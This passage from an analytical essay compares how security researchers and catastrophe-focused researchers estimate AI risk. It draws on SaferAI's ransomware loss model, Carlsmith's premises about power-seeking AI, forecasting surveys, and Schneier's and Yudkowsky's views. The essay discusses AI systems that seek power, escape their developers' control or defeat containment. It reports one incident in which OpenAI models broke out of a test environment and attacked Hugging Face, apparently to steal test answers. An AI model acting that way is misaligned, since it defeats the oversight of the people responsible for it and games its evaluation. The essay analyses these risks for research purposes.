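"Time horizon" can mean the period a person plans for or the date they expect the danger to arrive. Security work usually has a short planning period because defenders have to deal with this year's attacks. The collaboration tested beliefs about dates, but it can't show whether security researchers expect AI to become dangerous late or would give low estimates for 2100.

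The superforecasters are a partial comparison, because they also usually work on short-term questions. In one large forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Yet a group made up mostly of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 30% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. A security researcher who publishes only about next year's attacks could likewise hold a high long-run estimate that no survey has recorded. But the forecasting group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was very low, so asking security researchers to look further ahead might not bring their estimates closer to those of the catastrophe-focused group.

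Experience in security could make security researchers' forecast dates earlier or later. Those who have watched hospitals run outdated software for years may share the skeptics' belief that new technology spreads slowly, while those who have watched criminals adopt new tools within weeks may not share it.

The skeptics did not expect harms close to security work to come later than the concerned experts did. They gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, against the concerned experts' 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters on the standing panel were also slightly more worried than experts about a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If security researchers think like these forecasters, they disagree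 with the catastrophe-focused group mainly about how bad the harm will get, and much of that disagreement would remain with a later deadline.

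## How does each group's threat model produce a number?

Security-focused researchers who put a number on AI risk usually estimate what attacks will cost in an average year, while catastrophe-focused researchers usually estimate the chance that one irreversible event ever happens. Both break a story of harm into steps and multiply the numbers for each step, so the gap between their estimates comes more from the inputs than from the arithmetic. Security researchers can take many of their inputs from past attacks by people, but catastrophe-focused researchers have to judge how a kind of adversary that has never existed would behave.

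One detailed model from each group shows where the numbers come from. Neither is a survey, and other researchers in either field might well choose different inputs.

### From attackers to annual losses

A security researcher first identifies the attacker, the target, the route and the defenses in the way. The researcher then estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, what share of attempts succeed and how much loss each success causes. Multiplying the four estimates gives the expected loss per year.

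Suppose 100 criminal groups target regional hospitals by emailing staff links to fake login pages, and the hospitals have spam filters but no second login check. Each group makes 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the hospital $2 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and an expected loss of $100 million a year. The groups then start using an AI system that writes more convincing emails in less time. They now make 20 attempts each a year, and 8% succeed, so the totals rise to 2,000 attempts, 160 successes and an expected loss of $320 million. The modeler would attribute the extra $220 million to AI.

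*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates risk for nine kinds of attack. The team, led by SaferAI, combined types of attacker, target and route, and kept the combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and could plausibly benefit from AI. These range from amateurs redirecting invoices to states stealing secrets. The team expressed all harm in dollars, even for attacks on power grids that might also kill people.

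To estimate how often an attack succeeds, the team split it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 types of attacker behavior. In the most fully documented scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched flaw, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The table gives the team's best estimates for a gang without useful help from AI. It leaves out preparation, which the team assumed always succeeds.

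| Step | Chance of success if the attack has got that far |
|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the valuable files and backups | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Keep a remote connection open | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

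The team estimated that ten such gangs exist, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that each successful one costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

These inputs are rough. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200. The plausible number of gangs ranged from 1 to 40. But the team could compare the result with outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The comparison depends on the team's guess at how many people work in ransomware, so it can only show that the model has roughly the right scale.

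To estimate the effect of AI, the team ran a two-round Delphi study on one scenario. Nine cybersecurity experts judged how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking tests. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, so for the other eight scenarios the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of expert. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss.

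The simulated experts may have been too cautious. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups judged, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also gave a very wide range for the yearly loss if AI could solve every test, from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

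Anterola, Ball and colleagues applied the same kind of formula to newer systems in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime losses of roughly $500 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the increase would come from phishing and other cheap, high-volume attacks. They chose most of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no help, so the figure is mainly useful as an illustration.

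One strength of the approach is that researchers can check such a model against what actually happens. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that if a model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses hardly change, researchers can find the faulty input.

### Six premises and a 5% risk

The best-known calculation on the catastrophe side comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It considers AI systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith worries that instrumental convergence would lead such systems to seek power.

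Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
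| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Here, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. This definition includes events in which nobody dies, so it is broader than the one in the 2023 study of concerned experts and skeptics.

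Carlsmith's estimates for the middle premises depend mostly on how people would respond. He put premise 3 below 50% partly because ordinary testing should reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. He gave premise 4 a higher number because, if safe systems are much harder to build, less careful developers will probably use unsafe ones and others will feel pressure to keep up. Premise 5 requires much more than a trillion dollars in damage, which is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The world could absorb that and still regain control.

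In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't fully explain the increase, because even certainty about premise 1 would raise the product from 5.1% to only 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

Small disagreements about the premises can greatly change the final risk in a calculation like this. Doubling premise 3 to 80% doubles the final risk to 10%. Raising Carlsmith's probability for each of the first five premises by 10 percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

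The same premises can also produce a skeptic's estimate. Someone who gives 90% to premise 1, agrees with Carlsmith on premises 2 and 6, and gives 12% to each of premises 3 to 5 would arrive at 0.12%. That matches the skeptics' median in the 2023 study, but only as an illustration, because the study used a different deadline and definition. This person would disagree with Carlsmith mostly about premises 3 to 5, which concern how AI systems would behave and whether people could stop them.

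### Is it fair to multiply?

If each probability correctly assumes that the earlier premises are true, the product is the chance that all six are true. But people may not be able to estimate such probabilities well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on aligning AI with human interests, argues that splitting a prediction into many stages tends to make the outcome look less likely than it is. He calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

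One reason is that people find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. By premise 5, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars in damage, and any earlier warnings did not prevent it. Someone who still pictures today's governments and companies will probably give too low a number.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If someone never gives a premise more than 80%, the product is at most 51% for three premises and 11% for ten. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

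Carlsmith accepts the last point, treats the 5% as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. To check whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three. Their probabilities were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Rewording the premises as ways for things to go well gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement between these versions is weak reassurance, as Carlsmith admits, because he had already got used to the first answer. A better test would randomly assign people the long or short version.

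Carlsmith's more general reply is that a single overall guess has its own bias, because it hides how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many steps. Carlsmith also says 5% might be too high, both because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and because the people Carlsmith talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it.

Security models can go wrong in the same way if they include only one route to an attack. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who needs a pathogen and could make it from synthetic DNA, take it from a laboratory collection or find it in nature. If each route has an independent 20% chance of working and the terrorist can try all three, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A model that included only one route would underestimate that chance by more than half.

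Security researchers can find such mistakes more easily than catastrophe researchers can. If a ransomware model leaves out an important attack route, its predicted losses will probably fall short of what victims report. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 5% estimate this way, because there is no record of past outcomes to compare it with.

### What each method leaves out

The cyber models have no term for an AI system that pursues its own goals. In these models, AI can change how many people attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but a person always decides to attack. The SaferAI team mentions loss of control as a risk in its introduction, so the omission reflects the subject it chose and doesn't mean it considers the risk negligible.

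Adding the AI system as one more attacker would not solve the problem. The models start from past attacks and estimate how much AI multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts and so on. If an attack has never happened, the starting number is zero, so the result is zero however large the multiplier. The team says entirely new threats would need a different approach.

Anterola and colleagues ran into similar limits. They laid out six steps in a biological attack, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, but found too little evidence to calculate expected deaths. They say AI that automates AI research could make loss of control more likely, but they did not model any path from it to harm. Instead, they proposed watching for sudden jumps in the speed of AI progress.

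An estimate of average yearly loss can also leave out rare disasters. In the hospital example, suppose one in 10,000 successful attacks spreads far beyond its target and causes $50 billion in damage. With 160 successful attacks a year, this would happen about once in 60 years but add $800 million to the expected yearly loss, far more than the $320 million from ordinary attacks. A few years of data would almost certainly not include such an attack. The SaferAI team acknowledges that its experts estimated averages and that modeling extreme losses separately would probably be more accurate.

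The catastrophe method, by contrast, covers the extreme outcome but has few observed frequencies to work with. Researchers can track AI progress for premise 1 and commercial demand for premise 2. But they have no record of power-seeking AI systems causing trillion-dollar damage, so they cannot count how often people regained control afterwards.

Carlsmith also leaves out catastrophes that people cause with AI, such as a dictatorship using it to take permanent control, and catastrophes in which AI systems have bad goals but don't seek power. A full estimate of existential risk from AI would have to include these.

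Unlike the cyber models, the catastrophe calculation accounts for how people react. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents turned some countries against nuclear power, and so assigned lower probabilities to the middle premises. The SaferAI team did not model new defenses, because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. A researcher who thinks defenders will catch up quickly should therefore lower the cyber estimates. But Carlsmith's 5% already accounts for people's responses, so lowering it for the same reason would require expecting a better response than Carlsmith does.

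### Can threat modeling measure harm from the system itself?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that security methods are unsuitable for measuring the harm an AI system causes. Security means protecting a system from outside threats, such as a hacker who wants to steal data, whereas safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings. Threat modeling was designed for security, so a thorough threat model of a chatbot could list every way to break into it and still miss the harm it does when it works as intended.

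Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, and it directly criticizes proposals to find AI harms through bug bounties and security scoring systems. These scoring systems rank individual vulnerabilities, often subjectively, and don't examine a whole system's design. Khlaaf would still use threat modeling as one part of a broader safety assessment, because an attacker who manipulates an AI system can make it dangerous to others.

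This is a good reason not to treat a low security risk as a low overall risk. It is a weaker objection to the cyber models described above because they use threat modeling in an ordinary way, with the victim's network as the system to protect and AI as one of the attacker's tools.

Khlaaf's argument doesn't support high estimates of catastrophe either. Khlaaf says nobody yet has a sound way to work out how likely AI systems are to fail, and recommends assessing each system for a specific use under specific conditions, as regulators do for aircraft designs. Khlaaf also criticizes AI researchers for equating alignment with safety, because a system that does exactly what its makers want can still hurt people.

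The line between safety and security becomes less clear if an AI system works against people. Carlsmith compares such a system with a nuclear accident. A system that seeks power would try to spread and to defeat the people containing it, while radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to do either. Security thinking would then apply again, with the AI system as the attacker and human institutions as the target.

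### How security thinking can raise an estimate

People trained in security learn to assume that a capable opponent will look for flaws everyone else has missed. Yudkowsky applied this habit to AI under the name "security mindset", a phrase that the security expert Bruce Schneier had popularized. On this view, the makers of a very capable AI system need a good argument that it can't go wrong, and their failure to think of a way it could isn't enough.

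Suppose developers identify 50 ways a system might escape their control, and they are 98% sure they have blocked each one. If the blocks fail independently, the chance that all 50 hold is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. An ordinary software fault might never expose a failed block, but a system that searches for gaps will probably find it.

A more capable attacker also changes the result of a calculation with many steps. The ransomware gang completes all nine steps 6.4% of the time, but an attacker with a 95% chance at each step would succeed 63% of the time. Someone who imagines AI as that kind of attacker could use the security method and still estimate a very high risk.

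But security experience can also support a lower estimate. The gang in the table fails in about 94% of its attempts, even though it knows of a flaw in every target. An attacker has more to do after finding a way in, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control might still need money, computers and human help before it could threaten humanity. Security researchers also know that organizations have had weak defenses for decades and that most survive being hacked.

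Whether the security mindset raises someone's risk estimate therefore depends mostly on whether they think a future AI system would be an adversary, and how capable they think it would be. Studying human attackers doesn't answer either question.

### Disagreement among catastrophe-focused researchers

Catastrophe-focused researchers don't share a single threat model either. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited to take an online survey answered questions about how an AI catastrophe might happen. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

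In one scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. In another, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually push people aside. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios, a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI, involve human adversaries.

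The five scenarios got similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" got 20%. But many respondents thought some scenarios were much more likely than others. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of them, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. More than two-thirds also thought the single hostile system was less likely than they had when they entered the field.

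The answers are more than six years old, and respondents may have changed their minds as AI has progressed. The answers also cover only how a catastrophe would happen, not how likely respondents thought one was. Two people could both estimate a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, one because of engineered viruses and the other because of AI systems that seek power. The person worried about viruses might have more in common with a security researcher who studies terrorism than with the other person.

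The survey also gives a rough idea of how much risk a calculation like Carlsmith's leaves out. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves have the wrong goals. If Carlsmith's premises covered all three and the respondents were right about the proportions, a 5% risk from power-seeking AI would imply about a 10% risk from AI overall.

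## When the harm is specified, do the estimates still differ?

Experts and superforecasters give similar estimates for AI-related disasters that kill dozens of people or cost billions of dollars, and for epidemics that kill 100,000. But they disagree widely about events that would kill a large share of humanity, even when the question defines those events just as carefully.

Most studies that specify the harm compare superforecasters with specialists in AI or biology. Cybersecurity experts answered the same questions in only one small survey, which included eight of them.

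### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians puts the chance of such an event by 2031 at roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

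Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Security researchers are familiar with most of these dangers, and none requires an AI system with goals of its own.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the threat-model explanation than it looks, because the two groups also agree about a lot of other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports similar forecasts from both groups on most questions about AI progress. People who already see AI in much the same way would probably agree about a limited disaster however the question was worded.

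The word "event" also leaves out much of what security researchers study. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, points out that cybercrime causes harm through many scattered incidents, while AI companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single large ones. A million frauds that cost $100,000 each would do $100 billion in damage but probably wouldn't count as an event.

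Other experts gave much higher numbers for similar harms. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that participants in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody acted to reduce the risk. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, but it is hard to see how overlap alone could bring that figure down to the panel's 16%, especially since the panel's estimate covers every kind of AI-driven event and requires far fewer deaths. The Delphi study's format and its use of volunteers may explain some of the difference.

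### A tenth of humanity

The panel survey also covered a global catastrophe (more than 10% of people killed) directly caused by AI. Participants answered for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
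|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether experts and superforecasters, who agree about the risk of 50 deaths, also agree about the risk of 800 million.

Older studies suggest that the estimates would still differ. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. In 2023, the concerned experts' and skeptics' estimates differed by a factor of 32 for an event that kills more than 60% of people. METR's small 2025 pilot fits the threat-model explanation least well, because its experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates even for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which is specific and far short of a global catastrophe.

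The panel's experts are also a poor proxy for catastrophe-focused researchers. Even assuming rapid progress, they gave 10% for 2100, lower than the 12% the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written reasons that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

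They may also have disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI risks were large on their own. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills a billion people, the first group would probably attribute the catastrophe to AI, but the second might not.

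The speed of AI progress makes much less difference to the forecasts of cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert's forecasts for later years were:

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Moving from slow to rapid AI progress raises the forecast for 2031 fraud losses by about half, but it raises the forecast chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 fivefold. Even the $70 billion forecast implies growth of about 22% a year, slower than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The experts did give a one-in-four chance that losses will reach at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid. Still, someone who forecasts fraud could reasonably care much less about how fast AI improves than someone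 who forecasts catastrophe.

### An epidemic that people cause

For the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. Most of the experts (27) knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models could match the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The superforecasters' results were similar. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, has said that superforecasters and specialists are relatively aligned on biological and cyber risk from AI.

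Most participants expected models to reach that level on the test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the participants should have raised their estimates well above 0.3%.

They also expected safeguards to help a great deal. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI.

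A later trial tested part of the danger directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use language models as well as the internet, and some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

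Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Here are the median predictions alongside what happened:

| Share who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
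| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst on this narrow question about laboratory work, even though they knew the most about laboratories, and the biosecurity experts ranked in the middle. The groups were small, and the differences between them are uncertain. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

All these forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing each other's forecasts, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. The concerned experts and skeptics of 2023 converged much less after arguing for eight weeks. The biologists may have converged more because their disagreement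 was partly about a testable step.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how much current models can help a novice. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with only 5% of those without.

### A worm that destroys data

The institute's main published work on AI-enabled cyberattacks seems to be a small survey that it developed with GovAI, with results described in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and the survey covered worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. The two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively in 2017. Both relied on an exploit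 leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits" because they work on widely used software, give the attacker high-level control and don't need anyone to click on anything.

Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. They first made forecasts for 2026 assuming that AI would not improve further. They then made forecasts assuming that anyone could download an AI model with no safeguards, and that it would let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit within three months.

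| Median forecast for 2026 | Cybersecurity experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A worm does at least $10 billion in damage | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI helps hackers write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI helps hackers write elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| Total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, without further AI progress | 0.095% | 0.1% |

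The security experts gave the higher estimate in every row but the last, always by less than a factor of three. These gaps are much smaller than the ones for extinction. The security experts' higher estimates also count against the idea that people in security give low numbers for everything, though nobody asked these eight about extinction.

They agreed about the total but disagreed about who would do the damage. Participants differed a lot, both within and between the groups, over how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Because two people with quite different threat models can arrive at about the same number, similar estimates are weaker evidence of a shared threat model than they first appear.

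None of these figures is strong evidence. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the $15 billion and $10 billion estimates implausible, because past worms suggest about $1 billion a year. The survey also predates Anthropic's Mythos model, which made both groups' forecasts of when AI would reach this level look too late.

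### A forecast that has resolved

Most of these questions have no answer yet, but one about a state cyberattack does. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened in December 2025 and covered attacks on critical infrastructure in 19 large economies before July 1, 2026. The threshold for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of just over $1 million could be enough. But the attack had to make substantial use of AI, and a government, a major security company or a similar body had to attribute it to a state or a state-linked group. Attacks by ordinary criminals didn't count, nor did spying that didn't disrupt operations.

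RAND resolved the question as "no". The last combined forecast of its 67 forecasters was 4%, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill because they made it just before the deadline, when they could see that no qualifying attack had come to light.

The result is also very weak evidence about whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. A forecaster who said 4% had given the actual outcome a 96% chance, and one who said 10% had given it 90%, so the first thought a "no" was only 1.07 times as likely as the second did. It would take dozens of such questions to tell the two apart. The "no" doesn't show that no state carried out such an attack, because investigators can take longer than six months to work out who was responsible and how much the attackers used AI.

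Specifying an event has a drawback, because the conditions that let RAND settle the question also exclude much of what worries security researchers, including criminals.

### Different dangers, or only rarer ones?

The simplest version of the threat-model explanation, that people have different events in mind, probably accounts for a lot of confusion in conversation. It can't explain the gap in the tournament or the 2023 study, where everyone received the same definition.

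A more plausible explanation is that people agree about the event but disagree about how it could happen. A worm or an engineered virus needs a human attacker, and all forecasters have some idea of how such people behave. Many of the extinction scenarios that worry catastrophe-focused researchers require an AI system to turn against people, and forecasters disagree about whether that will happen at all.

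I doubt that the two groups' estimates differ only because rare events are harder to estimate, which is the main alternative to this account. That difficulty should spread out the estimates within each group without raising one group's median far above the other's.

The biological forecasts fit that pattern. Individual answers about a large outbreak differed enormously, yet in the earlier study the experts and superforecasters had similar medians. A gap between medians needs a systematic cause, such as superforecasters starting from a probability near zero for anything unprecedented while experts start from the numbers their colleagues use.

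Rare events don't always produce a gap between the groups' estimates either. The tournament's two groups nearly agreed about asteroids, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that they also nearly agreed about a natural pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the biological experts 0.85%. On the other biological risks, the superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than the experts. Natural epidemics and asteroid impacts both have long historical records on which to base an estimate.

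To count as catastrophic, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page notes that this is roughly 10,000 times the disruption that any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Records of past attacks are therefore only of limited help, and a forecaster has to judge how often a small disaster turns into a huge one.

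A modest disagreement about how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises can produce a large gap between estimates. Suppose two forecasters both give a 65% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people. One thinks that each time the minimum death toll is multiplied by ten, the event becomes 60% as likely as before, and the other thinks 75%.

| Deaths | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Ratio |
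|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 65% | 65% | 1 |
| At least 100,000 | 12% | 25% | 2 |
| At least 800 million | 1.6% | 8.2% | 5 |

Two researchers could have the same attackers and accidents in mind and differ only in how often they expect people to contain the damage. The panel's experts disagreed about the same thing in their written reasons.

Researchers could test whether the cause of the harm matters by holding the death toll fixed. They might ask both groups how likely it is that a tenth of humanity dies from a virus that terrorists designed with AI, and then how likely it is that the same number die because an AI system acted on its own. If the groups disagreed only about the second, that would support the threat-model explanation. They might disagree about both, since the tournament's two groups differed by nearly as large a factor on nuclear war, which needs no hostile AI.

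## What do the two sides say in reply to each other?

In their public replies to each other, security specialists and catastrophe-focused researchers agree about more than their language suggests. Both expect people to misuse AI systems and the systems to break rules while carrying out instructions. They disagree mainly about whether a far more capable system could turn such failures into a worldwide disaster before anyone stopped it.

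Only a handful of prominent people have taken part in these exchanges, so the exchanges help explain how someone arrives at a high or low estimate but not how common that reasoning is. Bruce Schneier and Thomas Dullien are security researchers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who stress ordinary security defenses, but security is not their main field.

### Schneier's signature, endorsement and genies

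Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on computer security, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The same week, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI to nuclear war and pandemics, which he considered serious risks but "not something to panic over".

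Someone who makes this comparison could still think AI has a substantial chance of causing a global catastrophe, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill more than a tenth of humanity. They could also think it has almost no chance of causing extinction. Schneier gave no probability for catastrophe or extinction.

Schneier's reasons in 2023 were largely about timing. He agreed with Narayanan and two other researchers that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects annoying machines to appear long before dangerous ones. That October, in *AI Risks* (2023), he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called the most worried researchers "doomsayers" and repeated Brooks's view that people would see the danger coming and have time to change course.

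A reader of Schneier's blog replied that AI risk had seemed a distant concern only because powerful AI had seemed distant, and that many people now expected powerful AI within ten years. Later events have supported the reply. In an August 2026 article listed among Schneier's *Essays* (2026), he and the mathematician Kasra Rafi still judged AI models to be nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared three months later.

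In 2025 Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that if anyone builds an AI smarter than humanity with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Schneier's endorsement, which appears in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, calls it a sober book about "the very real risks of AI" and urges both skeptics and believers to understand the arguments, but he did not say they were right. Another endorser, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he was skeptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction. Schneier's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

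Schneier rejects the remedy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an international treaty that bans research leading to superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Schneier responded in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that all attempts to control AI are futile, including a pause in research, because rival models are only months behind and anyone can run the open models. He wants governments to make sure defenders have the best AI.

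A person can think a ban is impossible and still think the danger is enormous, so we can infer little from this about Schneier's risk estimate. But it weakens one of his earlier reasons for calm. The attack was the kind of early warning that Brooks had predicted, yet Schneier no longer thought people could change course by controlling the technology. He can still hope that defenders keep up with attackers, though this is less reassuring than having time to stop.

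Yudkowsky and Soares never expected warnings to help much. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their claim that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks" and objects that assessing it would take another book. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that safety methods tested on a weak AI may fail on one strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus replies that they don't explain why the change from weak to strong AI should be so abrupt.

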